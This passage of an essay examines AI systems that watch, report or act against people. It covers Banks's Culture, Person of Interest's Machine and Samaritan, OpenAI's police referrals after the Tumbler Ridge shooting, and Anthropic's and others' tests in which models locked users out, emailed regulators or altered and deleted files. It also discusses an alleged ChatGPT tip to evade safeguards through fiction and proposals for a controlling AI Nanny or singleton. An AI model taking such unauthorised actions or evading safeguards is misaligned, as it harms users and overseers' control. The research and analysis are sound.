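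The lack of a threat arguably makes the argument stronger. Lazar was prepared to excuse unaccountable power in a grave and urgent emergency, if nothing less objectionable would work. The situation in Azad was certainly grave, but Contact had known about it for decades, long enough to tell the public and hold a vote. The people being tortured did need help urgently every day, as a defender might point out, but so would the victims of any cruel society in the galaxy, and by that standard the emergency would never end.

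### Banks's readers in Silicon Valley

Boucher and McAvan are interested in the novels mainly because so many technology executives admire them. Elon Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described, and SpaceX named two floating landing platforms after ships in *The Player of Games*. Mark Zuckerberg chose that novel for his book club, Jeff Bezos has called the series a favourite, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it the best picture of a future after human-level AI.

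Boucher and McAvan argue that these readers miss the novels' irony. Without it, the novels seem to mean that wise machines will eventually make everyone rich and free, and that some manipulation and harm along the way is acceptable. Special Circumstances then becomes a model for doing wrong now for the sake of a better future.

The evidence for this is thin, because none of the executives' statements that Boucher and McAvan quote mentions Special Circumstances. They infer from the name of Musk's family office, Excession, that he sees himself as a superior intellect manipulating everyone else towards a goal only he can see. A company name is weak evidence for that. Boucher and McAvan do concede that fiction has influenced the executives without determining what they do.

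Their best example is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who cites *The Player of Games* in a 2024 essay and writes that "The Culture's values are a winning strategy". The novel partly supports this, because Gurgeh's style of play reflects the society he comes from. But Gurgeh was blackmailed into playing, and his opponent was playing under a secret threat. Amodei's sentence leaves out the part of the Culture that arranged the match, though that doesn't mean he endorses it.

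Banks would have agreed with an executive who did approve of Special Circumstances. He said in interviews that it was right to interfere, and he meant it. Boucher and McAvan can reply that a novel may contain more wisdom than its author's opinion of it. *Look to Windward* supports them, because Quilan spends most of the book missing his wife even though Banks believed the statistics favoured the Culture.

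## Person of Interest: secret killings on a machine's word

Special Circumstances does most of its killing abroad. *Person of Interest*, an American television series (2011–2016), depicts a similar service inside a democracy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a reclusive programmer named Harold Finch and his partner, Nathan Ingram, build a surveillance AI called the Machine for the United States government and sell it for a dollar. Smithsonian Magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society* describes how the Machine follows everyone in America through phone networks, GPS satellites and cameras. The Machine predicts who will be involved in violence.

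The Machine labels terrorist threats "relevant" and passes them to a military intelligence unit, whose agents often kill the suspects. It labels ordinary murders "irrelevant" and deletes those cases every night. Finch gets them through a back door and hires John Reese, a former CIA officer, to help him prevent the murders. A few officials and a senator know about the government programme, but voters don't.

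### A number and nothing else

The Machine identifies a suspect only by a Social Security number. According to the article *The Machine* on the fan-written Person of Interest Wiki, the Machine inserts the number into an FBI or NSA report without indicating its source. Most people who see the number assume an intelligence agency supplied it, and some call the source "Research".

Finch designed the Machine this way to protect people's privacy. Officials can't read a stranger's messages or use the Machine to find a troublesome journalist. According to TV Tropes, he also gave the government no plans or documentation, so it couldn't adapt the technology for other purposes. These are good protections, and the real surveillance systems in The Hague and New Orleans had nothing as strict.

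A bare number can also make people investigate before they act. *This Is the Next World*, in PopMatters, points out that Finch doesn't know whether the person is about to commit a crime or suffer one. He and Reese have to follow each person to find out. Used this way, the number is only a tip, and they can check it against their own evidence.

The government's agents treat the number more like a verdict. In the episode "Relevance" (2013), Sameen Shaw shoots the targets and her partner, Cole, does the research. Cole discovers that Aquino, whom Shaw killed on orders, was getting money from the American government, not from Hezbollah as they had believed. According to Gizmodo's *Person of Interest delivers one of the best hours of TV*, Aquino was apparently killed because he had built the facility that housed the Machine. When Cole asks for an internal investigation, their employers lure both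 agents into an ambush that kills him. Shaw had never asked where the numbers came from because she assumed that someone was getting them by torturing prisoners.

If that is why Aquino died, Finch's design had a serious weakness. It stopped officials from asking the Machine about an enemy, but it couldn't stop them from giving Shaw an enemy's number and telling her it came from Research. Since genuine numbers arrived without evidence, she had no reason to be suspicious when a false one did too.

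Officials can also misread a genuine number. In "4C", the Machine warns officials about Owen Matthews because an assassin plans to crash a passenger plane to kill him. The officials think the danger is that Matthews will embarrass the government by testifying. A sentence of explanation might have made the real threat clear, but the Machine has to put Reese on the plane to deal with it.

Requiring an official to approve each killing would not help much if he saw only the number. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Machine flags 100 people and is wrong about five. If the official approves every number, he sends agents to kill five innocent people. If he rejects 20 numbers at random, he will on average spare one innocent person and 19 attackers. If he could see the evidence, he might spare four of the five innocent people and hardly any attackers.

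The Machine makes mistakes. After Finch rebuilds it in the last season, it loses track of time, classifies its own allies as threats and sends an assassin after Reese. Finch and Reese work out what went wrong because they can see how it is behaving. An inquiry into an old killing would be much harder. For years the Machine erases its memory every midnight and keeps only its basic programming and the relevant numbers, so investigators could learn that it had flagged someone but not why.

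Some people are killed to protect the programme's secrecy. Officials arrange the bombing that kills Ingram, who was about to expose the Machine, and have Cole killed for asking about Aquino. A defender of the programme would have to weigh these deaths against the attacks it prevents, but nobody outside the programme can make that comparison.

### Samaritan

Samaritan is a rival AI run by Decima Technologies, a private intelligence company. Decima's director, John Greer, offers it to a senator as an improvement on the Machine because it "not only listens but obeys". It will find anyone the government names. Taking such requests would remove Finch's protection against abuse, but the government soon discovers that it can't control Samaritan either.

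In "Control-Alt-Delete" (2015), the official in charge, known only as Control, watches agents attack four alleged terrorists whom Samaritan has identified. One of them, Yasin Said, escapes. Control wants to see what is on his laptop, but Samaritan denies her access. When she tracks him down, he tells her that an unknown employer hired him and his friends as programmers, but she kills him anyway.

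Samaritan later has its operatives secretly kill people it classifies as disruptive, including some who only might get in its way. It also tests officials' loyalty by letting Control believe that it plans to bomb the Supreme Court. When she tries to stop the attack, Greer reveals that there was no bomb and has her taken away.

Finch and Samaritan both limit what officials learn, Finch to prevent them from misusing the information and Samaritan to prevent them from interfering. An agent who receives a name and no reasons can't tell which kind of machine sent it. A benevolent system that trains people to act on unexplained orders also makes them easier for a malevolent one to use.

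### The congressman in the study

The April 2014 episode "Death Benefit" tests Finch's own side. By then a militant group called Vigilance has exposed the government's programme, and officials have cut their link to the Machine. Finch receives the number of Congressman Roger McCourt, who chairs the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor. McCourt publicly criticises government surveillance, so Finch and Reese assume that Decima wants him dead, and Reese poses as a Secret Service agent to protect him.

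They are mistaken. According to the scene-by-scene account on Person of Interest Wiki, Decima's men are guarding McCourt because he has agreed to rush through a law that would let Samaritan use the government's surveillance feeds. In return, Decima has been giving him stock tips. Reese concludes that he, Finch and Shaw are the threat to McCourt, and that the Machine sent McCourt's number because it wants them to kill him.

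The Machine never tells them to kill anyone. It sends the same kind of number it sends when it wants somebody rescued, so they have to guess which it wants. Finch believes it would ask for a death only to save a great many lives, so they infer that something terrible must be coming. But this reasoning is circular. They think the Machine wants McCourt dead because he is so dangerous, and they think he is so dangerous largely because the Machine seems to want him dead.

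Reese wants to go ahead. He asks whether they would be sacrificing one life to save many, and reminds Finch that they once failed to act against a corrupt policeman who then killed their friend Joss Carter. He also has a good answer to Finch's claim that the Machine was never meant to kill. The government had been killing people based on its information for years, so Finch can hardly object to the principle now just because he is directly involved.

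Finch replies that McCourt is not a terrorist, only "an opportunistic and corrupt pawn" (quoted in Person of Interest Wiki's *Death Benefit*). A terrorist with a bomb will kill people himself, whereas McCourt will help to pass a law, and many other people will have to act before anyone dies. The reviewer in Doux Reviews' *We're entering uncharted territory* (2014) is likewise disturbed that the case against McCourt rests on what his non-violent actions might lead to.

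The wiki compares the choice to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The comparison leaves out the hardest part of Reese's situation, which is that he can see only McCourt, while a bystander at the switch can see the trolley and the five people. The comparison also makes McCourt look more innocent than he is, since the person on the side track has done nothing to endanger the other five.

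Another objection is that killing a legislator to block a bill takes the decision away from the people who elected him. A defender could reply that McCourt has already cheated them by selling his influence, but that is a reason to expose him rather than kill him. Finch could give his evidence of insider trading to the authorities or a newspaper. This might come too late to stop the law, but other members of Congress would at least learn who was behind it.

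### Trusting the Machine

Shaw's argument is simpler. She says that six months earlier she would already have shot McCourt, but she has got used to saving people, and they have managed that only by trusting the Machine. If it wants him dead, she argues, they should trust it about that too.

The Machine's impressive record consists mostly of predicting crimes a few days ahead. In those cases Finch and Reese could follow someone and see the danger for themselves. Predicting what a law will lead to in several years is different, and if they kill McCourt, they will never find out whether the prediction was right.

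Viewers are likely to share Shaw's trust. The Doux reviewer has "come to profoundly trust the Machine" and says that it has done only good, overlooking the suspects government agents killed on its information. Most episodes encourage this trust by showing that a number was important and ending with a rescue. In MediaCommons' *Terror TV and Person of Interest*, a media scholar argues that the series fetishises the data mining and cameras that make these rescues possible, even though it presents inescapable surveillance as unsettling.

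Other scholars emphasize the warning. In *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance* (2023), Grondin and Hogue call the series a cautionary tale about the national security state, and they are interested in how such stories help shape the social order. *Tales from the cyborg society*, an article on AI in fiction, treats the use of private data for social control as the series' central theme. Parke, who teaches English, values the show's debates and flashbacks as an unusually detailed treatment of information ethics. These readings can all be right. "Death Benefit" is uncomfortable partly because earlier episodes have made it feel reasonable to trust the Machine.

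### What sparing him costs

Finch refuses to take part in a murder whatever the consequences. Reese draws his gun and goes into the study where McCourt is sitting. The police then storm the house and find McCourt on the couch, but viewers learn only later that he is alive. The wiki says Reese spared him, while The AV Club's review, *Person Of Interest*, says the raid ended the argument before anyone had settled it.

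The consequences are bad. The police shoot Shaw in the leg as the group escapes, and Finch leaves the others. McCourt promises the senator that the law will pass, and Greer gets a 24-hour trial of Samaritan in New York, which he uses to hunt for Finch. In the next episode, Finch makes an exception to his refusal to kill. According to The AV Club, he is willing to let Reese and Shaw "kill them all" if Decima harms Grace, the woman he loves.

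It is not clear that Reese should have fired. The wiki's claim that McCourt's death would have stopped Samaritan and prevented mass casualties seems too confident. At the end of the third season of *Person of Interest*, Greer blows up a courthouse and blames Vigilance, a group he secretly founded. The senator then gives Samaritan full access to the government's feeds. Greer could have used McCourt's murder in much the same way, since the unsolved assassination of a congressman would have been a strong argument for more surveillance.

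### Who answers for the death

We usually blame people for a death only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. The government's programme divides that knowledge among several parties. The Machine has the evidence, the official knows that a machine chose the target but not why, and Shaw knows how the target behaved but not that a machine chose him. This arrangement can protect people from blame as plausible deniability does, though it isn't meant to.

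Dennis Thompson, who also proposed second-order publicity, called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Machines that learn add another difficulty, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). If neither the designers nor the operators can predict or control what such a machine will do, it seems unfair to blame them for it, and blaming the machine makes little sense.

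Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths that result. Governments often respond to this worry by having a person pull the trigger. The programme in *Person of Interest* does that, but Shaw can't question the number she receives, so she does little more than carry out the killing.

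Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply to Sparrow in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They think the technology should be judged by whether it distributes risk fairly, and that some killer robots could meet this standard. We already accept that when a bridge built to a sound safety standard collapses, people may have died without anyone being to blame.

This is a reasonable reply for a weapon that regulators can test, and Simpson and Müller conclude that the public has a responsibility to regulate such weapons. But nobody can set an acceptable error rate for a programme whose errors are secret. The people who might be killed by mistake also don't know they are at risk.

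Thompson held individual officials responsible for what they contributed. He accepted ignorance as an excuse unless the official was negligent in not knowing. On this view, Shaw's excuse for killing Aquino is weak. She might not have discovered the truth by asking, but Cole's example shows that an agent could at least find out that something was wrong. Control's excuse for killing Said is worse, because she had asked for the evidence, been refused it and heard his explanation before she fired. The officials who built a system of killing on unexplained numbers are responsible for that choice even if they could not have predicted any particular mistake.

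Many people may be to blame. But suppose the Machine mistakes an engineer for a terrorist and Shaw kills him. If his family asked why, Shaw could describe her orders and the official could show them the Machine's number, but even if both were punished, the family still wouldn't learn why the Machine flagged him.

Later in the series, Finch lets the Machine answer questions, which gives up some of the protection he had wanted. Near the end, he has to decide whether to release a computer virus that will destroy both Samaritan and the Machine. The Machine could release the virus itself, but it shows him its simulation of a world without it and then leaves the choice to him. Unlike Reese outside McCourt's study, Finch knows what he is being asked to do and can explain why he does it. But the virus will also wreck computers around the world without their owners' consent.

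## Chatbots that report or act against their users

The Machine in *Person of Interest* is fiction, but AI companies already scan private conversations for signs of coming violence and sometimes report users to the police. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), a post mostly about users in distress, OpenAI wrote that when it detects a ChatGPT user planning to harm others, it passes the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company may tell the police. At the time, it was not reporting people who might harm themselves, because it wanted to respect their privacy.

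A ban is coercion in the wide sense because it removes an option the user had, but the user knows that it happened and who did it. A police referral is covert, at least at first. OpenAI doesn't promise to tell users when it reports them, and there are good reasons not to warn someone who may be about to attack.

### Users who did not know

The disclosure made many users angry. Noor Al-Sibai complained in Futurism that OpenAI had buried it in the middle of a long post about mental health. According to heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, the company had not yet answered whether it scans every conversation, including those of paying customers whose chats it has agreed not to use for training. It was also unclear whether OpenAI would call the police where the user lives or where the company is based.

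In June 2025, two months before the post, OpenAI's staff had already considered whether one user's conversations met a threshold for calling the police. So a user who read the post in August learned of a rule that the company might already have applied to her.

This matters because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't put in a letter. A man who describes a violent fantasy about his boss may be trying to get rid of it, and he may keep it to himself if he knows a stranger might read it. Therapists have long faced the same difficulty. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held in *Tarasoff* that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Many therapists deal with this by explaining at the first session what they can't keep confidential, so that patients can decide what to say. ChatGPT's users got this explanation late, and only if they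 read the post.

### The account OpenAI had banned

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and a sibling at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school, five of them children, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the killer's account, and human reviewers had considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", so the company closed the account and told nobody. After the killer's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

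Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the shooter had described scenes of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. The day after the shooting, OpenAI representatives attended a previously scheduled meeting with provincial officials but did not mention their concerns, according to TVN24's *OpenAI nie powiadomiło policji. Teraz rząd szykuje kroki prawne*, which cites the Canadian Press. The representatives asked for a police contact the following day.

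Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Engadget, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In September the province sued the company in California, alleging that managers overruled the reviewers' recommendation of a referral and that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". No court has tested these allegations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of similar claims by victims and their families, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia.

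The province may be right about the call, but it is hard to be sure. Castanet reports that police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, so they knew something about the household without OpenAI's help. In the *Tarasoff* case, the therapist called the campus police, who detained his patient, thought he seemed rational and let him go. The patient later killed the woman he had talked about. But a description of a shooting might have led officers to ask about guns in the house, which they might not do on an ordinary welfare visit.

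OpenAI has refused to give the province the conversations, so people outside the company can't easily judge its June decision. Mother Jones has since published details of what it says the conversations contained. According to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), ChatGPT allegedly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If that is accurate, ChatGPT was helping her, and the failure to call the police is only part of the complaint.

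### Where to set the threshold

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a time before the company will consider calling the police. In a letter sent sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police, and that some of the work on the criteria had been done several months earlier. If the looser criteria were already in use by early February, OpenAI might have found this account by reviewing its old bans. The government later asked the company to review its past cases.

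OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gives a fuller account of the procedure. Software flags conversations, and trained staff read them in context and look for patterns over time. Serious cases get a deeper investigation, and mental health experts help with difficult ones. Users can appeal a ban, but this does little for a user whom the company has quietly reported to the police, because he can't appeal a decision he doesn't know about.

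With a lower threshold, a company reports more attackers but also more harmless people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 users are planning an attack. Under strict criteria, the company refers 40 of them to the police, along with 60 harmless people. Under looser criteria, it refers 70 of them and 3,000 harmless people. The looser criteria catch 30 more attackers but add 2,940 mistakes, or 98 for each additional attacker. This might be worth it if a mistake means a polite visit from the police, but it looks much worse if armed officers arrive at the home of a teenager who writes horror stories. The police may also give the dangerous users less attention if they have to deal with 3,070 names instead of 100.

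Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects such mistakes. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he recalls that automatic reporting of child abuse images caught parents who had photographed their children in the bath. Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law, calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in the Lethbridge Herald's *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). The law professor Michael Geist also worries about privacy. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he says people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and he sees no significant difference between emails and chatbot conversations.

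The comparison with email is a good one, but Google only carries emails between people, whereas ChatGPT gives answers that may make an attack more likely. OpenAI therefore has more reason to notice what is going on. That doesn't mean it should tell the police, since it could also refuse to answer or end the conversation.

OpenAI has been criticized both for watching its users and for doing too little about one user it watched. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, points out that these seemingly opposed complaints share a problem, which is that a private company decided alone and nobody outside could examine its reasons until after people had died. A rule to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and swamp the police, but if a company keeps its reporting threshold private, the public can't tell whether its system works.

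Canada's Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced in June 2026, would change part of this. According to Voice Online's *New act will prevent children under the age of 16*, it would require chatbot companies to be open about their thresholds for reporting users who intend to harm themselves or others, and an independent Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules. Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) notes that the bill would not require companies to call the police, although British Columbia had asked for that. The bill was still before Parliament in late September.

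This seems about right. A public threshold partly meets Lazar's publicity requirement, and the individual referrals can stay secret. An attacker could use the published rule to phrase his questions more carefully, but he could probably do that already, if Mother Jones is right that ChatGPT explained how. Checking the cases just below the threshold is harder. The June decision was one of those, and a commission that read only the company's safety plan would never have seen it.

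### A model told to take initiative

At OpenAI, software does the first sorting and people decide whom to report. A language model with access to email can report someone without a person making that decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described this in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, in a section on "high-agency behavior". A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that the developer publishes when it releases the model.

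Anthropic's testers put Claude in invented situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong. They gave it command-line access and an instruction such as "take initiative". Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes on his blog the finding that Claude would frequently take "very bold action", including locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. In one published example, Claude was working for a fictional drug company, found evidence of falsified safety data from a clinical trial, and emailed regulators without being asked.

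Anthropic has stressed that the behaviour was not new, and that it had appeared only in tests where the model had unusually wide access to tools and special instructions to take initiative. This is a fair point about the tests, but it is less reassuring about ordinary use, because companies increasingly give models wide access to tools and a manager might well tell a model to take initiative. Anthropic seems to have recognised this, since it advised users to be careful with such instructions in ethically questionable settings.

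The bold actions also differ in how much room they leave for someone else to correct a mistake. A regulator who gets an email from the model can look at the evidence and decide to do nothing. When the model locks a user out, it has already decided on a penalty and imposed it. Both actions are covert if the user doesn't know that the model is acting against him.

### How often models inform

Researchers have since studied when and how often models do this. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a testing tool that uses AI agents to put other models through invented situations and draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 starting instructions and observed whistleblowing, among other behaviours (*Petri*, 2025). According to The Decoder, whether a model reported misconduct depended heavily on how much autonomy it had and whether the organisation's leaders were complicit.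 Some models tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. The researchers suspected that the models were often responding to cues from a familiar kind of story rather than weighing the harm.

Agrawal and colleagues reached compatible results that November in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* Their agents blew the whistle more often when the instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when the task was complicated or when they had an obvious alternative. People behave in roughly the same way, but this variation means that a rate measured in one setting does little to predict the rate in another.

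*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) gave 12 models the routine job of reading a company's internal documents, summarising them and writing a log. Each model went through 128 scenarios five times. The scenarios came from 16 fields, including aviation, energy and health care. Half revealed serious wrongdoing, such as a firm that had improperly booked $847 million of revenue and decided to delete the records. The other half looked the same but contained no wrongdoing. The models could also send emails and export, alter or delete files, though nobody had asked them to.

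The instructions came from SnitchBench, an earlier informal test by the programmer Theo Browne. They told the model that its outputs "will not be monitored, so please behave". An employer is unlikely to write that, and it may lead a model to treat the situation as suspicious.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini contacted outsiders, such as regulators, journalists or the police, in 0.3 per cent of its runs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 14.4 per cent. The table shows how often four openly available models did the same. The rates for innocent documents are calculated from the study's averages, which is possible because each model was given equal numbers of both kinds of document. The last column covers "uncensored" versions of the models, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests.

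| Model | Documents showing wrongdoing | Innocent documents (calculated) | Wrongdoing, uncensored version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.4% | about 9% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.5% | about 1% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | about 3% | 18.4% |
| Qwen-Coder-32B | 7.2% | about 5% | 5.0% |

Gemma reported wrongdoing most often, but it also reported innocent companies to outsiders about one time in eleven. Mistral was best at distinguishing guilty companies from innocent ones, while Qwen hardly distinguished them.

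Keluskar and colleagues conclude from the last column that safety training can cause whistleblowing. In their view, teaching a model to care about the public also leads it to report its employer. The figures for Gemma and Mistral support this conclusion, but Llama blew the whistle slightly more often without the training. The uncensored versions of Mistral and Llama also came from a separate project, Dolphin, and may differ from the originals in ways other than safety training.

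The models also exported, changed or deleted files, which is harder to admire. A model that emails the regulator and then alters the records ruins the evidence for its own report. Unauthorised conduct as a whole was more common in the uncensored versions of Llama and Qwen.

Keluskar and colleagues credit the low rates of the GPT-5 models to training that teaches them to rank instructions by source and put the deploying company's first. They think this makes a model predictable, as businesses need. It could also make the model reliably help a company do wrong. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tests for this opposite failure. In its scenario, an AI agent monitors employees' messages at an invented firm. One employee finds evidence of fraud and confronts the chief executive before going to the authorities. The chief executive harms the employee and tells the agent to delete the evidence.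 Some agents helped with the cover-up, so we can't assume that a model that never informs on anyone is harmless.

A newer study, *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026), examines whether an ordinary assistant with no duty to supervise anyone tells anybody when it finds a hidden message it had no part in writing. It matters a good deal who the assistant tells. If it tells its own user that someone has hidden instructions in a document, it isn't acting behind the user's back, and the user can decide what to do.

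### Crimes that never happened

The crimes in all these tests were invented. Whenever a model emailed a regulator about the falsified trial or the 847 million dollars, it was accusing a company of something that hadn't happened, based on documents made up to see what the model would do.

If the model believed the documents, the test shows how easily someone can use fabricated documents to get it to make a false accusation. If it suspected a test, it may have been acting out the role the story suggested, and we have learned little about what it would do at a real company. Models do sometimes notice that they are being tested. *I must delete the evidence* lists this as a possible weakness in its experiment, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes that make test scenarios more realistic for the same reason.

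Some of the tests are also designed to find bad behaviour. In later simulations, Anthropic staff devised settings where an agent's failure would be harmful, ran them, and presented as case studies the transcripts that showed compelling evidence of it. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but not how often it would do it. Keluskar and colleagues give rates, though mostly for small models from 2025 or earlier, which may have worse judgement than the larger models companies now use. We would need records of real deployments to predict how models will behave in practice, but companies are unlikely to publish their confidential documents or their failures.

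### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. In it, Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, once it had tried everything else. But the company doubts that Claude's judgement is good enough yet, and adds that mistakes would do serious harm and that society has made no arrangements for AI whistleblowers. For now, it wants Claude more or less to rule out such reporting. Claude may object, ask for authorisation or refuse to continue. It may also report a concern through a channel that someone with the proper authority has allowed it to use.

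The constitution is stricter about deception. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, and this includes white lies. It can withhold information, and it doesn't always have to explain why it refuses a task. An AI system that followed this rule could refuse to open a ticket gate for a man it thought dangerous, but it couldn't tell him that the gate was broken.

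Anthropic also asks Claude not to help anyone gain or use power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether people gained the power through a process widely recognised as fair or through fraud, coercion or deception, whether others can check the power and undo its effects, and whether its holders act openly or conceal what they do. Lazar applies similar standards to governing power. A secret programme of coercion by AI would do badly by these standards however kind its purpose, even if Claude ran it.

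OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, more bluntly forbids a model to adopt goals of its own beyond its instructions. One of its examples is acting as an enforcer of law or morality, by whistleblowing or vigilantism. Under this rule and the company's policy on violent users, the model talks to people and the staff decide whom to report. This keeps a person in charge of each accusation, but the staff work for the company, and after Tumbler Ridge many Canadians have little reason to trust its judgement.

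The legal scholar Gilad Abiri would probably object to both documents, however good their contents. His *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) discusses an earlier and much simpler Anthropic constitution. He grants that published principles let the public see and debate a company's aims, though they don't explain why a model made a particular decision. He also objects that a private company wrote them alone, and so asks everyone else to trust it with political choices. He proposes that the public help draft a constitution through hearings and citizens' assemblies, and that developers be required to use it in training every leading model in the country.

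The public might well choose different rules on whistleblowing than the companies have. After the shooting, many people in British Columbia might have voted for a chatbot that called the police itself. Abiri's proposal would give such a rule an authority that no company can give it. But that authority wouldn't make the rule wise, and a government that treats criticism as a crime could write a constitution requiring every chatbot to inform on its users.

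### Lead in the water

One objection to restraint is that a good agent would sometimes act. Suppose an AI system at a water company finds that managers have been altering the lead readings. It raises the matter, and they tell it to carry on. It can refuse, but the managers will use another system, and children will go on drinking the water. Most of us would think badly of a human engineer who refused but didn't call the regulator. Anthropic more or less concedes the objection when it admits that its rule may require Claude to fall short of what an exemplary professional would do.

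False alarms are the most obvious reason for holding back, and the measured rates suggest how common they might be. If one document in a hundred reveals real wrongdoing, a model with Gemma's rates would send outsiders about 43 justified reports and roughly 900 unjustified ones for every 10,000 documents. A model with Mistral's rates would send about 28 justified reports and a little over 100 unjustified ones. A regulator who received these reports might soon stop reading them and miss the one about the lead.

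In the water case, though, this reason is weaker than it looks. An inspector can have a sample tested, so a false report wastes only a little of her time. Falsely accusing a named person of planning a murder does much more harm. A better model would also make fewer mistakes, so this is at most a reason to wait.

The engineer can visit the sampling site or ask a colleague whether the figures have an innocent explanation. If she does report, she can put her name to it and answer questions under oath. The AI system usually can't do any of this, and it often sees only the files it is given. A competitor who wants to damage the company could email the system forged readings so that it accuses the company. The same trick might work at every other company that uses the model, so it could cause many scandals on the same day, whereas deceiving one engineer would cause only one.

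A defender of machine whistleblowing could answer that people also fool human whistleblowers with forged evidence, and that we deal with this by investigating. That is right, and it is why the lack of institutions for handling reports from machines matters so much. Agencies that take reports from employees can question them, protect them and punish them for lying. They have few such procedures for reports from software, and its maker, owner and user may all disown the report.

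A law could instead require any AI system that handles water tests to report altered readings directly to the regulator. Managers would know this from the start, so the reporting would not be covert, and the model would be doing a job that a legislature had given it. Managers might keep the bad readings on paper to hide them, as they might with any inspector they know about. Still, this seems a better way to protect the children than hoping a model will break its rules at the right moment.

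It doesn't help where no such law exists, and in those places a ban on whistleblowing will sometimes allow harm that a good agent would have prevented. The ban still seems right for now, mainly because of the forged readings. A model that can't check anything outside its files has no good way to tell a real crime from a careful forgery, and if it reports in secret, the managers who could show that the readings are false can't do so until after someone has accused them.

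## Proposals for a protective superintelligence

Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models not to police people on their own initiative. Some writers have proposed giving that job to a far more capable system, because they fear that somebody will otherwise build a technology that kills billions of people. The AI system, or the people who control it, would prevent the disaster by force. Several of the proposals involve a superintelligence, a machine much better than people at almost every kind of thinking.

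### A nanny for the planet

In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building an "AI Nanny", a powerful but limited AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do). It would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to get safely through the Singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves faster than anyone can follow. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), describes a Nanny with mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance, and also considers one that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

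The Nanny would mainly coerce people who wanted to build something more powerful, though it would have to watch everyone to find them. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, it would block any technology that hindered it and hand over control to another AI at a set time. The best argument for it is that some mistakes can't be undone. If people need fifty years to learn how to build a superintelligence safely, and somebody could build an unsafe one in ten, then something has to delay the unsafe one by forty years.

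Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that anyone programming a safe Nanny would have to solve most or all of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence. The objection is serious because the Nanny was supposed to give people time to solve those problems. Limiting its intelligence might make some of them easier, but a system strong enough to stop every rival laboratory could also do enormous damage if its goals were slightly wrong.

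Secrecy isn't essential to the plan. Goertzel raised the question publicly, and people could debate and vote on a Nanny before anyone built it. Its individual acts would probably be secret, though, because a team that learned how the Nanny had found it would hide better next time. The wiki entry also says the Nanny's programming would refer to "humanity's extrapolated desires", roughly what people would want if they knew more. A machine can consult those desires without asking or telling anyone, as Asimov's Machines did.

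### One power at the top

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), he says it could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, so a singleton can be good or bad. It is attractive because it would end arms races. Two states that fear each other's weapons could both stop building them if a stronger power would restrain whichever attacked.

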